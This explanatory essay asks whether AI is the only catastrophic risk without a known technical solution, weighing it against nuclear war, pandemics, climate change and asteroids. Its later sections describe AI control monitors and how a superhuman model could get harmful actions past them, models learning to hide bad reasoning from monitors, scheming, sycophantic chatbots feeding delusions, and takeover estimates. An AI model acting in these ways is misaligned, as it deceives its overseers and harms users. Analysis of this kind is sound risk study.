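# Is AI the only catastrophic risk without a technical solution?

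## The claim and the words it depends on

In May 2023 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told Reuters that artificial intelligence might be a more urgent threat to humanity than climate change. His research helped create the neural networks that today's AI systems run on, and he had just left Google so that he could talk freely about the risks. In Reuters' *AI pioneer says its threat to world may be 'more urgent'* (2023), he says that with climate change "you just stop burning carbon" and things will be all right in the end, but with AI "it's not at all clear what you should do".

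People who warn about advanced AI often draw the same contrast, and many draw it more broadly than Hinton did that day. The broader claim is that AI lacks a known technical solution, while the other catastrophic risks have one and need only political will. Political will here means the readiness of those in power to order, pay for and enforce a measure that somebody already knows how to carry out.

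Hinton has repeated the narrower version several times. In October 2024, just after learning that he had won the Nobel Prize in Physics, he told the prize's website in a call that climate change was "just a question of the political will", and put some of the blame on large companies that profit from carbon. He said he wished he had a simple recipe for AI, but he did not (Nobel Prize Outreach, *Geoffrey Hinton*, 2024). Two months later, in Stockholm, he described two steps, in which scientists first work out what causes a problem and agree on how to fix it, and then somebody gets politicians to act. With AI, he said, "we haven't finished the first thing yet" (University of Toronto, *U of T's Geoffrey Hinton delivers Nobel lecture alongside co-laureate*, 2024). He had not changed his mind by November 2026, when he told an audience in Toronto that we do not know how to keep a superintelligent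 AI under control (Field, *'Sock puppets'*, 2026).

The contrast packs three claims together:

1. AI has no known technical solution.
2. The other catastrophic risks do have one.
3. Only a lack of political will keeps governments from using those solutions.

Each of these claims can be true or false independently of the others. Suppose nobody knows how to make a very capable AI safe, and nobody knows how to stop a large nuclear attack either. Then AI lacks a technical solution, but it is not the only risk that does. Or suppose researchers have a vaccine that works against a new virus and every government is eager to buy it, but factories cannot make enough of it for another year. People would then die because of limited manufacturing capacity, even though there is a solution and the will to use it.

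The claim about the other risks is also several claims, each needing its own evidence, because the risks have little in common. Hinton's remark covers climate change, but it doesn't support the idea that governments could end the danger of nuclear war or pandemics with what they know today. The best-known public comparison of these dangers is a one-sentence statement from 2023, reprinted in Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*. Hundreds of prominent people signed it, calling on the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The statement ranks AI with the others in importance but doesn't address which of them anyone knows how to solve.

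### The dangers

A superintelligence is an AI system that outperforms the best humans at virtually all mental tasks, and nobody has built one yet. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend, even when it is more capable than they are. A misaligned system behaves in ways that conflict with those intentions. The fear is of a system that is both superintelligent and misaligned. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that more than 100 experts helped to produce for governments, describes the outcome as loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

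This could happen without malice on anyone's part. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) recounts Hinton's example of an AI given the task of reducing carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent system might conclude that getting rid of people would achieve this. A much more intelligent one would realise that its users wanted less carbon dioxide so that people could live better, but it might still take control away from them to get the job done.

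Experts disagree sharply about how likely any of this is. Hinton estimates a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI will kill everyone within the next few decades, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, replied that the figure is "not grounded on science" (Constantin, 2026, *'We're creating alien beings'*). Some of the experts whose work Bengio and colleagues survey find human extinction plausible. Others expect either that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

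Nuclear war is the oldest man-made danger on the list. *World nuclear forces*, an annual survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimates that nine states held about 12,187 nuclear weapons at the start of 2026. The United States and Russia own almost 86 per cent of them. Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads are on ballistic missiles kept on high alert, ready to launch at short notice. The total is still falling, but only because the United States and Russia are dismantling retired warheads, and SIPRI expects new warheads to start outnumbering dismantled ones soon. A war could begin by choice, miscalculation or false alarm. The explosions would kill people directly, and smoke from burning cities could also dim the sun and ruin harvests in countries that had no part in the fighting, though scientists disagree about how severe this effect would be.

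An engineered pandemic would start with a virus or bacterium altered or built in a laboratory to spread more easily, kill a larger share of those it infects or evade existing immunity. It might escape by accident, or somebody might release it on purpose. Because a pathogen copies itself, a small group with modest means could in principle do harm on a scale that would otherwise require an arsenal. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several AI companies added safeguards to new models because the companies could not rule out, from their tests, that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons.

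Climate change differs from both because it happens gradually. Carbon dioxide from coal, oil and gas builds up in the air and traps heat, so each additional tonne adds a little warming. The United Nations Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* projects warming of 2.8°C over this century under current policies, and of 2.3 to 2.5°C if every country fully carries out its pledges. The goal governments set in the Paris Agreement is to stay well below 2°C. Few researchers expect warming of this size to end civilisation by itself. It belongs in the comparison because it could do enormous damage and is the example Hinton chose.

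The last danger is an asteroid impact. About 66 million years ago, an asteroid some ten kilometres across struck what is now Mexico, and around three quarters of all species died out, including every dinosaur except the birds. Impacts of that size are extremely rare, but smaller objects that could destroy a city or a region hit the Earth more often. Asteroid impacts differ from the other dangers because people don't cause them, so there is no activity to cut back. People make warheads, pathogens, carbon dioxide and AI systems, and could at least imagine making fewer of them.

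### What counts as a technical solution

The standard definition of "technical solution" is stricter than the everyday one. It comes from *The Tragedy of the Commons*, in which the American ecologist Garrett Hardin (1968) defined a technical solution as one that "requires a change only in the techniques of the natural sciences" and asks for little or no change in people's values or morals. He complained that most scientific writing tacitly assumes the problem it discusses has such a solution. He thought that some problems do not, including population growth. He believed that farming the seas or breeding better wheat would not, as people hoped, let them escape the evils of overpopulation without giving anything up. He used the point to argue against the freedom to have as many children as one likes, but the definition does not depend on that argument.

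Hardin used noughts and crosses to show that problems without a technical solution exist. No amount of study or computing power will let a player beat an opponent who understands the game perfectly, because that opponent can block every line. A player can still "win" by hitting the opponent over the head or falsifying the records, but then they are no longer playing noughts and crosses. The player can also refuse to play, which Hardin remarks is what most adults do.

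Hinton's own example fits this definition awkwardly. "Stop burning carbon" is a clear instruction, and following it would remove the cause of the problem, but whether it is a technical solution depends on how people follow it. If engineers can replace every furnace, engine and power station with a clean one that does the same job at a similar price, only techniques change and the solution meets Hardin's test. If people have to fly less, build less or pay a good deal more, following the instruction requires a change in conduct, which is more like Hardin's adult declining to play.

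Abstention means removing a danger by not doing the dangerous thing. Every danger on the list except the asteroid has one: burn no carbon, keep no warheads, engineer no pathogens, build no superintelligence. If abstention counts as a solution for climate change, the person drawing the contrast should explain why it doesn't count for AI. In 2023, when asked about an open letter that called for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful AI systems, Hinton told Reuters that a pause was "utterly unrealistic". That is a judgement about what people will agree to do, and the same judgement could be made about giving up coal.

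### Three things "no technical solution" can mean

Someone who says that a danger has no technical solution may mean that nobody has found one yet, as with any open research problem. Bengio and colleagues use this sense when they call AI alignment "an open scientific problem", and Hinton used it in Stockholm when he described the unfinished first step. Such a problem needs research, which might produce an answer next year or never. Governments with the political will can fund that research, but they can't mandate a solution because nobody yet knows what it would be.

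The speaker may mean instead that a solution exists but is not ready, as was once true of penicillin. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria. In February 1941 doctors in Oxford gave the purified drug to a policeman who was dying of an infection, and he began to recover. Then their supply ran out, and he died in March. The doctors knew the drug worked but had no way to make enough of it. In cases like this money and determination help a great deal, because they get factories built and trials run, and it can be hard to say where the technical obstacle ends and the political one begins. But even a fully determined government has to wait for the work to be done, and the catastrophe may happen first.

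Or the speaker may mean what Hardin meant, that technique alone cannot solve the problem however long the research goes on. More laboratory work could then make matters worse if it persuades people that they need not change their behaviour. This is the strongest meaning and the hardest to establish. Hardin's claim about noughts and crosses can be checked by working through the possible games, but nobody can work through the possible futures of a weapons technology. A claim of impossibility about the real world therefore usually rests on an argument about the structure of the situation, for instance that an opponent will answer every improvement with another.

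These meanings are easy to confuse, and Hinton's own remarks do not all fit the same one. His comment that it is "not at all clear what you should do" suggests a solution that nobody has found yet. At a conference that same month he went further and said, "I'm not sure there is a solution" (Daniel, 2023, *The 'godfather of A.I.' says his technology is a bigger threat*), which leaves open the possibility that none exists. By November 2026 he sounded more hopeful about what could be done, telling Kennedy (2026), in *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*, that people could still do many things to prevent extinction by AI. But he also said they were putting nowhere near enough work into figuring out how to live alongside a superintelligence, which is at least partly a lack of will.

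### The positions people take

Some people think the contrast is true. *Won't AI differ from all the historical precedents?*, a page of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, comes close to this view in saying that nuclear weapons and nuclear power plants "seem dramatically simpler to manage than smarter-than ...". This is a claim about relative difficulty, so a reader could accept it and still think that nobody has solved the problem of nuclear weapons.

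Others hold that the contrast is false because the other dangers lack technical solutions too. This idea is older than the debate about AI. Hardin borrowed the phrase "no technical solution" from Jerome Wiesner and Herbert York, two scientists who had advised the American government on weapons. They had applied it to the nuclear arms race.

Others also reject the contrast, but because they think AI safety is held up by a lack of political will too. *The bottleneck is political will, not research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says, "We already know enough to act". Its author runs a think tank that lobbies for AI safety and admits to having a stake in the question. The author mostly means knowledge of policy, arguing that good practices exist, that governments do not enforce them, and that a serious system of regulation would probably remove most of the risk. The author could therefore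 accept that alignment is an unsolved scientific problem and still deny that it is the main obstacle.

A person can reject the contrast on both grounds, holding that nuclear war has no technical solution and that AI risk is largely a matter of will. On that view, the dangers differ in how much of each kind of difficulty they involve, and AI is not unique.

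## The case that AI alone lacks a known technical solution

One way to check the contrast is to imagine that every government were willing to do whatever was needed, and that every company and citizen obeyed. If someone could then write an order that would end the danger once people carried it out, only political will is missing. If not, something else is missing too.

Hinton has never formally set out this test, called the full-compliance test here, but it is implicit in his remark to Reuters that with climate change it is "very easy to recommend what you should do". He applied it only to climate change and AI, so anyone making the broader claim has to apply it to the other dangers too.

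### What willing governments would order

To address climate change, governments would order the replacement of fossil fuels by setting dates for closing coal and gas power stations, paying for wind, solar and nuclear plants, and ending the sale of petrol cars and gas boilers. Manufacturers already sell the replacements, and an official could estimate the cost of most of this. Hansson (2026), in *Is our embrace of AI naïve*, writes that "all the solutions have already been known for decades" and blames short-term profiteering for the failure to use them. His solutions include phasing out fossil fuels, reversing deforestation, consuming less, regulating world trade and ending the economy's dependence on growth. Only some of these are technical in Hardin's sense, because consuming less is a change of conduct. Ending dependence on growth is also much vaguer than closing a power station, and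 an official ordered to do it might not know where to start.

To prevent nuclear war, governments would order their weapons laboratories to dismantle their warheads. American and Russian technicians already dismantle retired warheads, so they would be doing more of the work they already know how to do.

Governments can order protection against a virus, even though they cannot order the virus not to exist. They could have factories make and store respirators, masks that seal against the face and filter the air, for everyone whose work keeps food, water and electricity flowing. They could also require companies that sell custom-made DNA to compare each request with the genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens before shipping, as some already do voluntarily. For asteroids, governments could order more telescopes and a spacecraft that can push an object off course.

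The exercise fails for AI. A government could order a company to make its future superintelligence safe, but the order would specify only the result, not how to achieve it. Similarly, a health minister in 1900 could have ordered doctors to cure tuberculosis, but the doctors would not have known what to do differently.

In July 2025, on the One Decision podcast episode *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop*, Hinton said he saw no chance of building an AI that is smarter than people but unable to wipe them out. A solution would therefore have to make the AI not want to, and "we don't know how to do that". He compared today's AI to a tiger cub, which is a safe pet only if its owner can be sure that it won't want to kill anyone when it grows up. Programmers can change what ordinary software does by editing a few lines of code, but a neural network gets its behaviour from the data it learns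 from, and Hinton thinks its makers have about as much control over it as parents have over a child.

Hinton doesn't say this about every problem with AI. In an interview two days before his Nobel lecture (Nobel Prize Outreach, *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, 2024), he was fairly relaxed about AI systems that discriminate. Engineers can freeze a trained system and measure its bias, which they can't do with a parole board, and he thought it fairly clear that they could make progress. He was much less sure about systems more intelligent than people. He said that anybody who says all will be well is crazy, and so is anybody who thinks AI will inevitably take over. His claim about AI is therefore about what people don't know, and it covers only the control of systems that nobody has built yet.

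The one thing he would have governments order is more safety research. In his October 2024 call with Nobel Prize Outreach, he said they could force the big companies to spend far more of their resources on it. A government could certainly do that, but it could not know what the researchers would find or whether they would find it in time.

### Soares and Yudkowsky

Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research non-profit, is more pessimistic than Hinton. In October 2025 a podcast host asked him whether superhuman AI would kill everyone. Soares replied that with anything like today's methods and understanding, "building it anytime soon would be a death sentence" (Clearer Thinking, *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?*, 2025). His answer was about current knowledge and didn't rule out people learning more.

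The host, Spencer Greenberg, objected that OpenAI's GPT-5 was clearly under better control than GPT-3 had been, so developers seemed to be making progress. Soares answered that two theories predict this improvement equally well. Developers may be learning to give AI systems the right goals, or the systems may be acquiring odd drives of their own that happen to produce helpful behaviour while the systems are weak. He said that telling the theories apart requires looking at cases where behaviour goes wrong. His main example was chatbots that feed a user's delusions, even though the same chatbots, when asked in the abstract, say that somebody in that state should get some sleep.

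Soares is right that good behaviour by weak systems cannot settle the matter. But if that behaviour fits both theories, it doesn't support the pessimistic one either, and a chatbot that flatters a disturbed user is a long way from one that would kill everybody. To connect the two, he relies mostly on a loose analogy to human evolution, which is a single case. His argument better supports the more modest claim that nobody can show that any known training method would still work on a superintelligence, which is all the contrast with other risks requires.

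Yudkowsky, his co-author, makes the same complaint about plans. In an essay on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), last updated in May 2025, he writes, "The worlds of humanity that survive have plans," and he doesn't think ours has one. He would accept a powerful AI that could carry out some enormous engineering task with less than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. He thinks researchers are not on course to manage even that. He doesn't call the problem impossible in principle, but he says they have to solve it in limited time and get it right on the first attempt that really matters, because a bad enough failure would leave nobody to try again.

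That restates the full-compliance test, and Yudkowsky concludes that willing governments would have no plan to carry out. But the essay is a long list of arguments about systems that don't exist, and few of those arguments can be checked by experiment today. Readers who find them weak will want to hear from people who train the most capable models.

### What the AI companies say

AI companies have a reason to say that they can control what they build, so when they say they can't yet, that is some evidence that they can't. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023) said that nobody yet knew how to train very powerful AI to be reliably helpful, honest and harmless. Newer statements are similar. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) says that obviously no one should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them, and that "this requires more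 technical work".

OpenAI aims to automate AI research, which could lead to recursive self-improvement, where AI systems design their own successors with little human help. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) says the company does "not yet know how to safely get all the way" there with aligned systems, and that it cannot assume safety work will keep pace with the rest of AI research.

On the same day, its chief scientist published *An Alien Mind*, an essay that explains why (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki describes two main ways to train a model to behave well. Developers can reward it for following written principles, which works well on average but may fail in situations unlike those in training. They can also choose training material that steers the model towards good behaviour, but if they then train it hard enough on very difficult tasks, it can learn to bend its good principles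 to complete them. Researchers lack a satisfactory theory of how a model will extend what it learned in training to new circumstances, and Pachocki doubts that they can develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. He says that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than the model before it, but concludes that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling up responsibly at full speed for much longer.

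The *International AI Safety Report*, written for governments and not for the companies, likewise treats alignment as unsolved.

Anthropic's papers for its share sale are weaker evidence than Pachocki's essay, in which a scientist explains which methods fall short and how, though their warnings look even more striking. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company told investors in October that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The company also said that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. But American law requires a company selling shares to disclose what could go wrong, and lawyers prefer to list too many risks rather than too few. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the list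 runs to 93 pages and includes the possibility that key staff might leave.

A sceptic could reply that frightening statements are good for business because they make the product sound powerful. Critics have accused Anthropic of this, as its chief executive Dario Amodei acknowledges. The suspicion is reasonable, but it applies more to vague talk of extinction than to an admission that a particular training method is brittle, since a company would have little reason to advertise that weakness.

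Amodei doesn't hold the strong form of the contrast. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says he believes AI can be built safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Two months earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he explained why he had come to support slowing down. When people proposed a pause in 2023, he thought they had no good answer for what to do with the extra time. Models were then so simple that studying their alignment was like doing psychology on bacteria. Today's models are capable enough to go wrong in ways researchers can learn from, and he thinks an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

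So Amodei would order a slowdown and use the time to study existing models. That is more definite than anything available in 2023, and if he is right, the gap between AI and the other dangers is closing. But he would still be ordering research, however promising, rather than the use of a known solution.

OpenAI hopes that AI itself will help solve alignment, since an automated AI researcher could also do alignment research and might find answers that people have not. The plan could work, but a government that adopted it would have to rely on such a system for alignment research before knowing how to make it trustworthy. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, sees a related circularity in Pachocki's essay, where the strongest reason for training much smarter models quickly is the need for defences against other AI.

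### Where the money and talent should go

People who accept the contrast usually conclude that alignment research needs far more effort. If the other dangers mainly require political action, another scientist can do little about them, but might make the discovery needed to solve alignment. Daniel quotes a post from May 2023 in which Hinton said that developers should keep developing AI but put "comparable resources into making sure it's safe". Hinton also thinks rival countries could share this research, since none of them wants AI to take over. He points out that the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to prevent nuclear war at the height of the Cold War.

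Yudkowsky is much less hopeful that money would help. He thinks a billion dollars given to the alignment field today would produce "mostly noise", because the field has no reliable way to recognise progress and rewards people for publishing on problems they can appear to solve. He would rather different people had entered the field earlier. In a world with better prospects, he writes, half of the people who went into string theory, a highly mathematical branch of physics, would have gone into alignment instead.

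Hansson draws the opposite conclusion from similar beliefs. He too thinks that the solutions to climate change are known and that nobody understands how AI models work inside, and he says that superintelligence would be impossible to control. But he wants the resources now "wasted on AI" to go to vital things.

The disagreement is possible because the lack of a solution doesn't by itself justify spending more on a problem. One also has to believe that more work would make a solution more likely. A million dollars buys a known number of respirators, but the same money spent on alignment research might produce nothing, or it might produce the idea that everyone was missing. If the stakes are as high as Hinton fears, even a small chance of finding that idea could justify the expense. But this argument depends on the size of the danger and the odds of success, so it would hold just as well if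 nuclear war turned out to be unsolved too.

### Two weak points

A critic can accept everything the companies say about alignment and still dispute the claim that the older dangers have known technical solutions. It is easy to write an order for each of those dangers, but full compliance might not be enough. Closing every coal plant would not remove the carbon dioxide already in the air, and cement works and airliners would still lack cheap substitutes for their fuels. Respirators protect only the people who have them. A state that has dismantled its warheads still knows how to build more. Assuming full compliance especially understates the difficulty of preventing nuclear war, because most of that difficulty comes from hostile governments, and the assumption removes them.

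The critic can also point out that there is an order for AI too: do not build superintelligence. Hinton told One Decision that this won't happen, because AI has too many good uses and because inspectors would need access to all of a rival's servers. But those are doubts about compliance, which the test assumes. He added that nuclear weapons, unlike AI, are only good for blowing things up. That may be a reason to think people would lose more by giving up AI than by giving up warheads, but it doesn't make "do not build it" harder to state than "take them apart".

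## The case that AI, too, is held back mainly by political will

Some researchers think governments could remove most of the risk from AI with a list of orders milder than "do not build it". One is Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to prevent harm from AI systems that may be misaligned. In a podcast interview in April 2025, he said that five years earlier he had expected solving misalignment to require a brilliant new idea. Now it seemed to him more like a list of 40 things to do, "none of which seem that hard", and a company that did them would probably solve most of the problem. But he had also become far more pessimistic about how many of them AI companies had the time or willingness to do.

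His change of mind makes more sense given that his team works on AI control, which means limiting the damage an AI system can do even if it is misaligned. Developers assume that their attempts at alignment may have failed and build checks around the system. For example, they can have a weaker model that they trust review a stronger model's actions, and replace any that look suspicious. These methods are cheap, need no scientific breakthrough, and let a company keep selling its AI.

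If Shlegeris is right, AI does better on the full-compliance test than Hinton's remarks suggest. A government could write an order that removed most of the danger, at least for a while, even if alignment remained an unsolved scientific problem.

### What companies and governments leave undone

A mid-2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that we already know enough to act, and the head of CeSIA, a French think tank, quotes Shlegeris in support of it. The essay relies partly on ratings by SaferAI, a non-profit that scores how well AI companies manage risk. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 35 per cent. A company that adopted every good practice SaferAI found across the companies would score 59 per cent.

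The gap between 35 and 59 is good evidence of a lack of will. Some company already follows each of those practices, so the others can hardly say that nobody knows how. The 41 points above 59 are harder to interpret, because companies may be avoiding known measures that cost too much, or nobody may have worked out how to carry them out. The score also measures how a company manages risk, and a company could do that very well without knowing how to align a superintelligence.

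The essay gives other examples. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and staff can read it to catch bad behaviour. This works only if developers don't train the model to make its reasoning look good, because it could then learn to hide bad behaviour. Anthropic has admitted to doing this by accident more than once. Researchers have also published an effective way to filter out dangerous requests, but more than a year later there was still no shared version that any company could install. Safety teams at different companies were building their own, and at smaller companies those teams are often a handful of people.

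The essay's best-known example is the screening of orders for custom-made DNA. Screening is relatively cheap and the US government's AI Action Plan mentions it, but it was still not compulsory when the essay came out. However, screening protects people against engineered pathogens, whether a person or an AI designed them, and does nothing to align an AI. The delay shows how slowly governments adopt even easy measures. That supports the claim that political will is the main obstacle to preventing pandemics at least as much as it supports the essay's claim that the same is true of AI.

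The author thinks the main reason for inaction is that most politicians and officials have never had a serious conversation about the danger. By the author's count, 40 members of the United States Congress, about 7 per cent, have publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control. Only about three have gone as far as the author would like. Of 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI, around 7 per cent raised something like loss of control, and fewer than 1 per cent described it as a threat to humanity's existence.

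Few people are trying to change this. The author estimates that about 500 people in 45 organisations work on the non-technical side of AI safety, whereas the United Nations climate talks have admitted 3,907 non-governmental organisations as observers. The author concedes that this comparison is loose, since the observers include industry groups. The comparison also suggests that a larger movement may not be enough, because even one the size of the climate movement has not put governments on course to meet the Paris goal.

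Some people who oppose new rules don't lack political will in the ordinary sense. Dean Ball, an American policy analyst, takes superintelligence fairly seriously but worries that if governments act now, they will lock in bad regulation. The head of CeSIA thinks the two of them disagree mainly because Ball considers catastrophe much less likely. Ball is therefore unlike a minister who accepts climate science but approves a coal mine anyway. Persuading him would take evidence about the danger, and some of that evidence would have to come from research.

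### What more will might buy

Ryan Greenblatt, who also works at Redwood Research, has tried to estimate how much difference political will would make to the risk of an AI takeover. He describes a range of plans that differ in how hard the world tries to prevent one. Plan D is roughly today's world, with perhaps ten people inside each company trying to put safety measures in place. Plan A is a strong, properly enforced international agreement to slow down AI development. He tentatively put the risk at about 45 per cent under Plan D and 7 per cent under Plan A.

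Greenblatt has since become less hopeful about Plan A. He and five others wrote the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that recommends a version of the plan. He now puts the risk at about 45 per cent under Plan D and 19 per cent under Plan A. Political will would still remove more than half of the risk, but the remaining risk is nearly three times his first estimate. The head of CeSIA, who reports both sets of figures, notes that the larger cut would require a near-ideal Plan A.

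His co-authors agree that Plan A would help a great deal, but they disagree about how dangerous the present course is. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports their estimates of the chance of avoiding a takeover. Under Plan D, the lowest is 10 per cent, given by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, and the highest is Greenblatt's 55 per cent. Under Plan A, the estimates range only from 70 to 81 per cent. Kokotajlo therefore expects an agreement to lower the risk by at least 60 percentage points, and Greenblatt expects it to lower the risk by 26.

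Another co-author, Eli Lifland, compared the plans in more detail. His figures, which Hamamoto reproduces, assume that the United States starts trying each plan in early 2029. The third column gives the time between the arrival of AI that can fully automate programming and the arrival of AI that could take over.

| Plan | What happens | Time | Chance of avoiding takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Countries agree to slow down and verify that the others do too | about 6 years | 72% |
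| B | The United States sabotages China's programme and spends the longer lead on safety | about 2 to 3 years | 50% |
| C+ | The United States slows its own companies by regulation | about 1.5 years | 45% |
| C | The leading company gives up part of its lead for safety | about 1.1 years | 40% |
| D | Companies race and spend at least 1% of their resources on safety | about 1 year | 25% |

Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers, though he is confident that Plan A is substantially better than B, C or D. Nobody can check such figures against a record of past takeovers. The figures are the beliefs of a few well-informed people, and Greenblatt's revision shows how much one of those beliefs can change.

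### Time also buys research

Even if the estimates were exactly right, they would not show that political will is the main thing missing. Plan A would make companies use the measures they already know, but it would also allow much more safety research. Hamamoto reports that it would allow about a million researcher-years of safety work, compared with 200 under Plan D, and 200,000 times as much computing power for that work. In the *AI 2040* scenario, alignment becomes a science only in 2038, nine years after the agreement.

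So Greenblatt and Lifland are comparing a world with little will and little knowledge to a world with a lot of both. Similarly, if patients who received both a drug and an operation did much better than patients who received neither, doctors couldn't tell which treatment had worked.

Separating the two would require an estimate for a world where every company adopts the known measures and nobody learns anything new. Plan C is the closest case in the table. It allows only about a month more than Plan D, yet Lifland thinks it raises the chance of avoiding a takeover by 15 percentage points, around a third of the difference between D and A. This suggests effort matters even when it adds almost no time. But the leading company would presumably put part of that effort into research too, and 15 points is a small difference between two guesses that Lifland doesn't much trust.

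A single percentage also doesn't show what a plan depends on. To address this, *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* proposes looking at the conditions each path to success requires and finding the path that requires the fewest. For Plan A to end with a safe superintelligence, the United States and China have to make a deal, the deal has to last, and researchers have to solve alignment before the deal collapses. Politicians can bring about only the first two conditions.

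Even Kokotajlo, who supports Plan A, called making a mind that is smarter than us and shares our values a "deep unsolved problem" in a July 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Cox 2026). He thought a decade probably wouldn't be enough if only humans did the research. He hopes that trustworthy AI researchers as capable as people, working in enormous numbers and a hundred times faster, could solve it in a few years. He still puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at about 15 per cent.

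In the same interview he explained why political will matters however good the science gets. Nobody can build a safe car without spending money on features like seat belts and airbags. Aligning a powerful AI may likewise take time and computing power that a company racing at full speed won't spare. This is a good argument against racing, but AI developers, unlike car makers, don't yet know which safety measures would work.

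### Where the list stops

The usual reply to Shlegeris is that his measures suit present and near-future systems, while the contrast between AI and other catastrophic risks is about superintelligence. He draws a similar line himself in *Buck's Shortform*, where he estimates the risk from AIs that scheme against their developers. He assumes that the AIs are powerful enough to be dangerous but "aren't wildly superhuman", that the developers put in a reasonable effort, perhaps a tenth of their budget, and that nobody makes fundamental progress on safety techniques. A list of known measures could be enough under roughly those conditions.

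The measures would probably weaken outside those conditions, because a trusted model can review a stronger model's work only while it understands enough of that work to notice something wrong. If the stronger model can plan in ways that neither the reviewer nor any human can follow, the reviewer may approve a harmful action because it looks harmless. People who favour control mostly accept this. They want to keep moderately superhuman systems in check long enough to use them for alignment research. Sceptics answer that an AI capable of the hard parts of that research would already be too dangerous to rely on.

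Shlegeris has also warned against taking too much comfort from such plans. In early 2023 he gave a talk about how companies might align very powerful AI if it arrived soon, using fairly obvious methods such as having AIs help people evaluate other AIs. He later regretted sounding so relaxed. He thought that if companies followed a plan like that within ten years, the chance of an AI takeover would be 10 to 20 per cent, which he called totally unacceptable. He suggested aiming for about 1 per cent instead. One way to get closer was to spread the automation of research over a decade instead of a year, which is largely a matter of will. Another was to develop much better arguments that a given AI is safe, perhaps by learning to read what happens inside it, which takes new knowledge.

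All this weakens the case that political will is the main obstacle, but how much depends on how hard alignment turns out to be. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of its scenario wrote that people might be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the moon. If so, an extra ten years would help little. Shlegeris's list suggests a much smaller gap, but mainly for systems that people can still monitor.

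The head of CeSIA concedes that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence reliably and that even Plan A might not be enough, but argues that a harder problem calls for more political will, because political will is what gives researchers time to work on it. This is persuasive as advice about what to do next, because companies that skip easy measures are unlikely to take hard ones, and the easy ones may prevent serious harm in the meantime. But it stretches the meaning of political will from readiness to use a known measure to readiness to make sacrifices for a search that may fail. Rodriguez and Cox note that under Plan A the pause could continue indefinitely if researchers never found an answer. The agreement would then protect people because nobody would be building the systems that the known measures can't handle.

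## What it takes for a danger to count as technically solved

People can agree on every fact about a danger and still disagree about whether anybody has solved it, because they apply different standards. A physicist may call a problem solved once someone has described a solution that breaks no law of nature, while a general may want to see the solution stop a real attack. Whether AI is the only catastrophic risk without a technical solution depends a good deal on the standard, and people who argue about this seldom say which one they are using.

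### How engineers grade maturity

Space agencies need an agreed standard because nobody can repair most spacecraft after launch. In 1974 Stan Sadin, a NASA researcher, conceived a seven-level scale for grading how mature a technology is. NASA adopted a nine-level version in the 1990s, and the US Air Force and much of industry now use very similar scales.

NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)* defines each level and the evidence needed to complete it. At level 1 scientists have observed and reported the basic principles, and a peer-reviewed paper is enough evidence. At level 3 they have calculations and laboratory tests that support the concept. By level 6 engineers have a prototype that deals with every critical scaling problem and works in realistic conditions. At level 9 the finished system has done its job on an actual mission.

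The scale doesn't account for cost, so a machine could reach level 9 and still be too expensive to build again. It also doesn't account for opponents, who can change their attack when they learn about a new defence. The cold and radiation that a spacecraft faces don't change when engineers improve its shielding.

Four broader levels that account for cost and opponents are easier to apply to dangers as different as warheads and viruses. They are a simplification made for this comparison, and neither NASA nor anyone else uses them as a standard.

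| Level of solution | What somebody has to show | Nearest NASA levels |
|---|---|---|
| Possible in principle | No law of nature rules the solution out | 1 to 2 |
| Shown at small scale | It works in a laboratory, an animal or a prototype | 3 to 6 |
| Working at full scale | It works at the size and speed the danger demands, at a cost someone could pay | 7 to 9, plus a price |
| Working against an opponent or in a real emergency | It works while an enemy tries to defeat it, or at short notice in an actual crisis | Part of 9, plus an opponent |

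The order isn't strict. In an epidemic, doctors may give patients an experimental drug before anyone can make it cheaply. Whether a cost is bearable depends on who is paying and how frightened they are, so the third level is partly political.

The first level requires very little. Birds showed that something heavier than air could fly, yet people watched them for thousands of years without learning how to build an aeroplane. A problem is solved in principle only when people know that a solution is possible and understand its outline.

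### The textbook from the future

Yudkowsky, who is among the most pessimistic people in this debate, puts alignment on the first level, since he doesn't call it impossible in principle. In his essay for MIRI, he imagines that we get a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing all the simple ideas that turn out to work reliably. He thinks people could probably use it to build an aligned superintelligence in six months. They don't have that knowledge now and may not get it in time.

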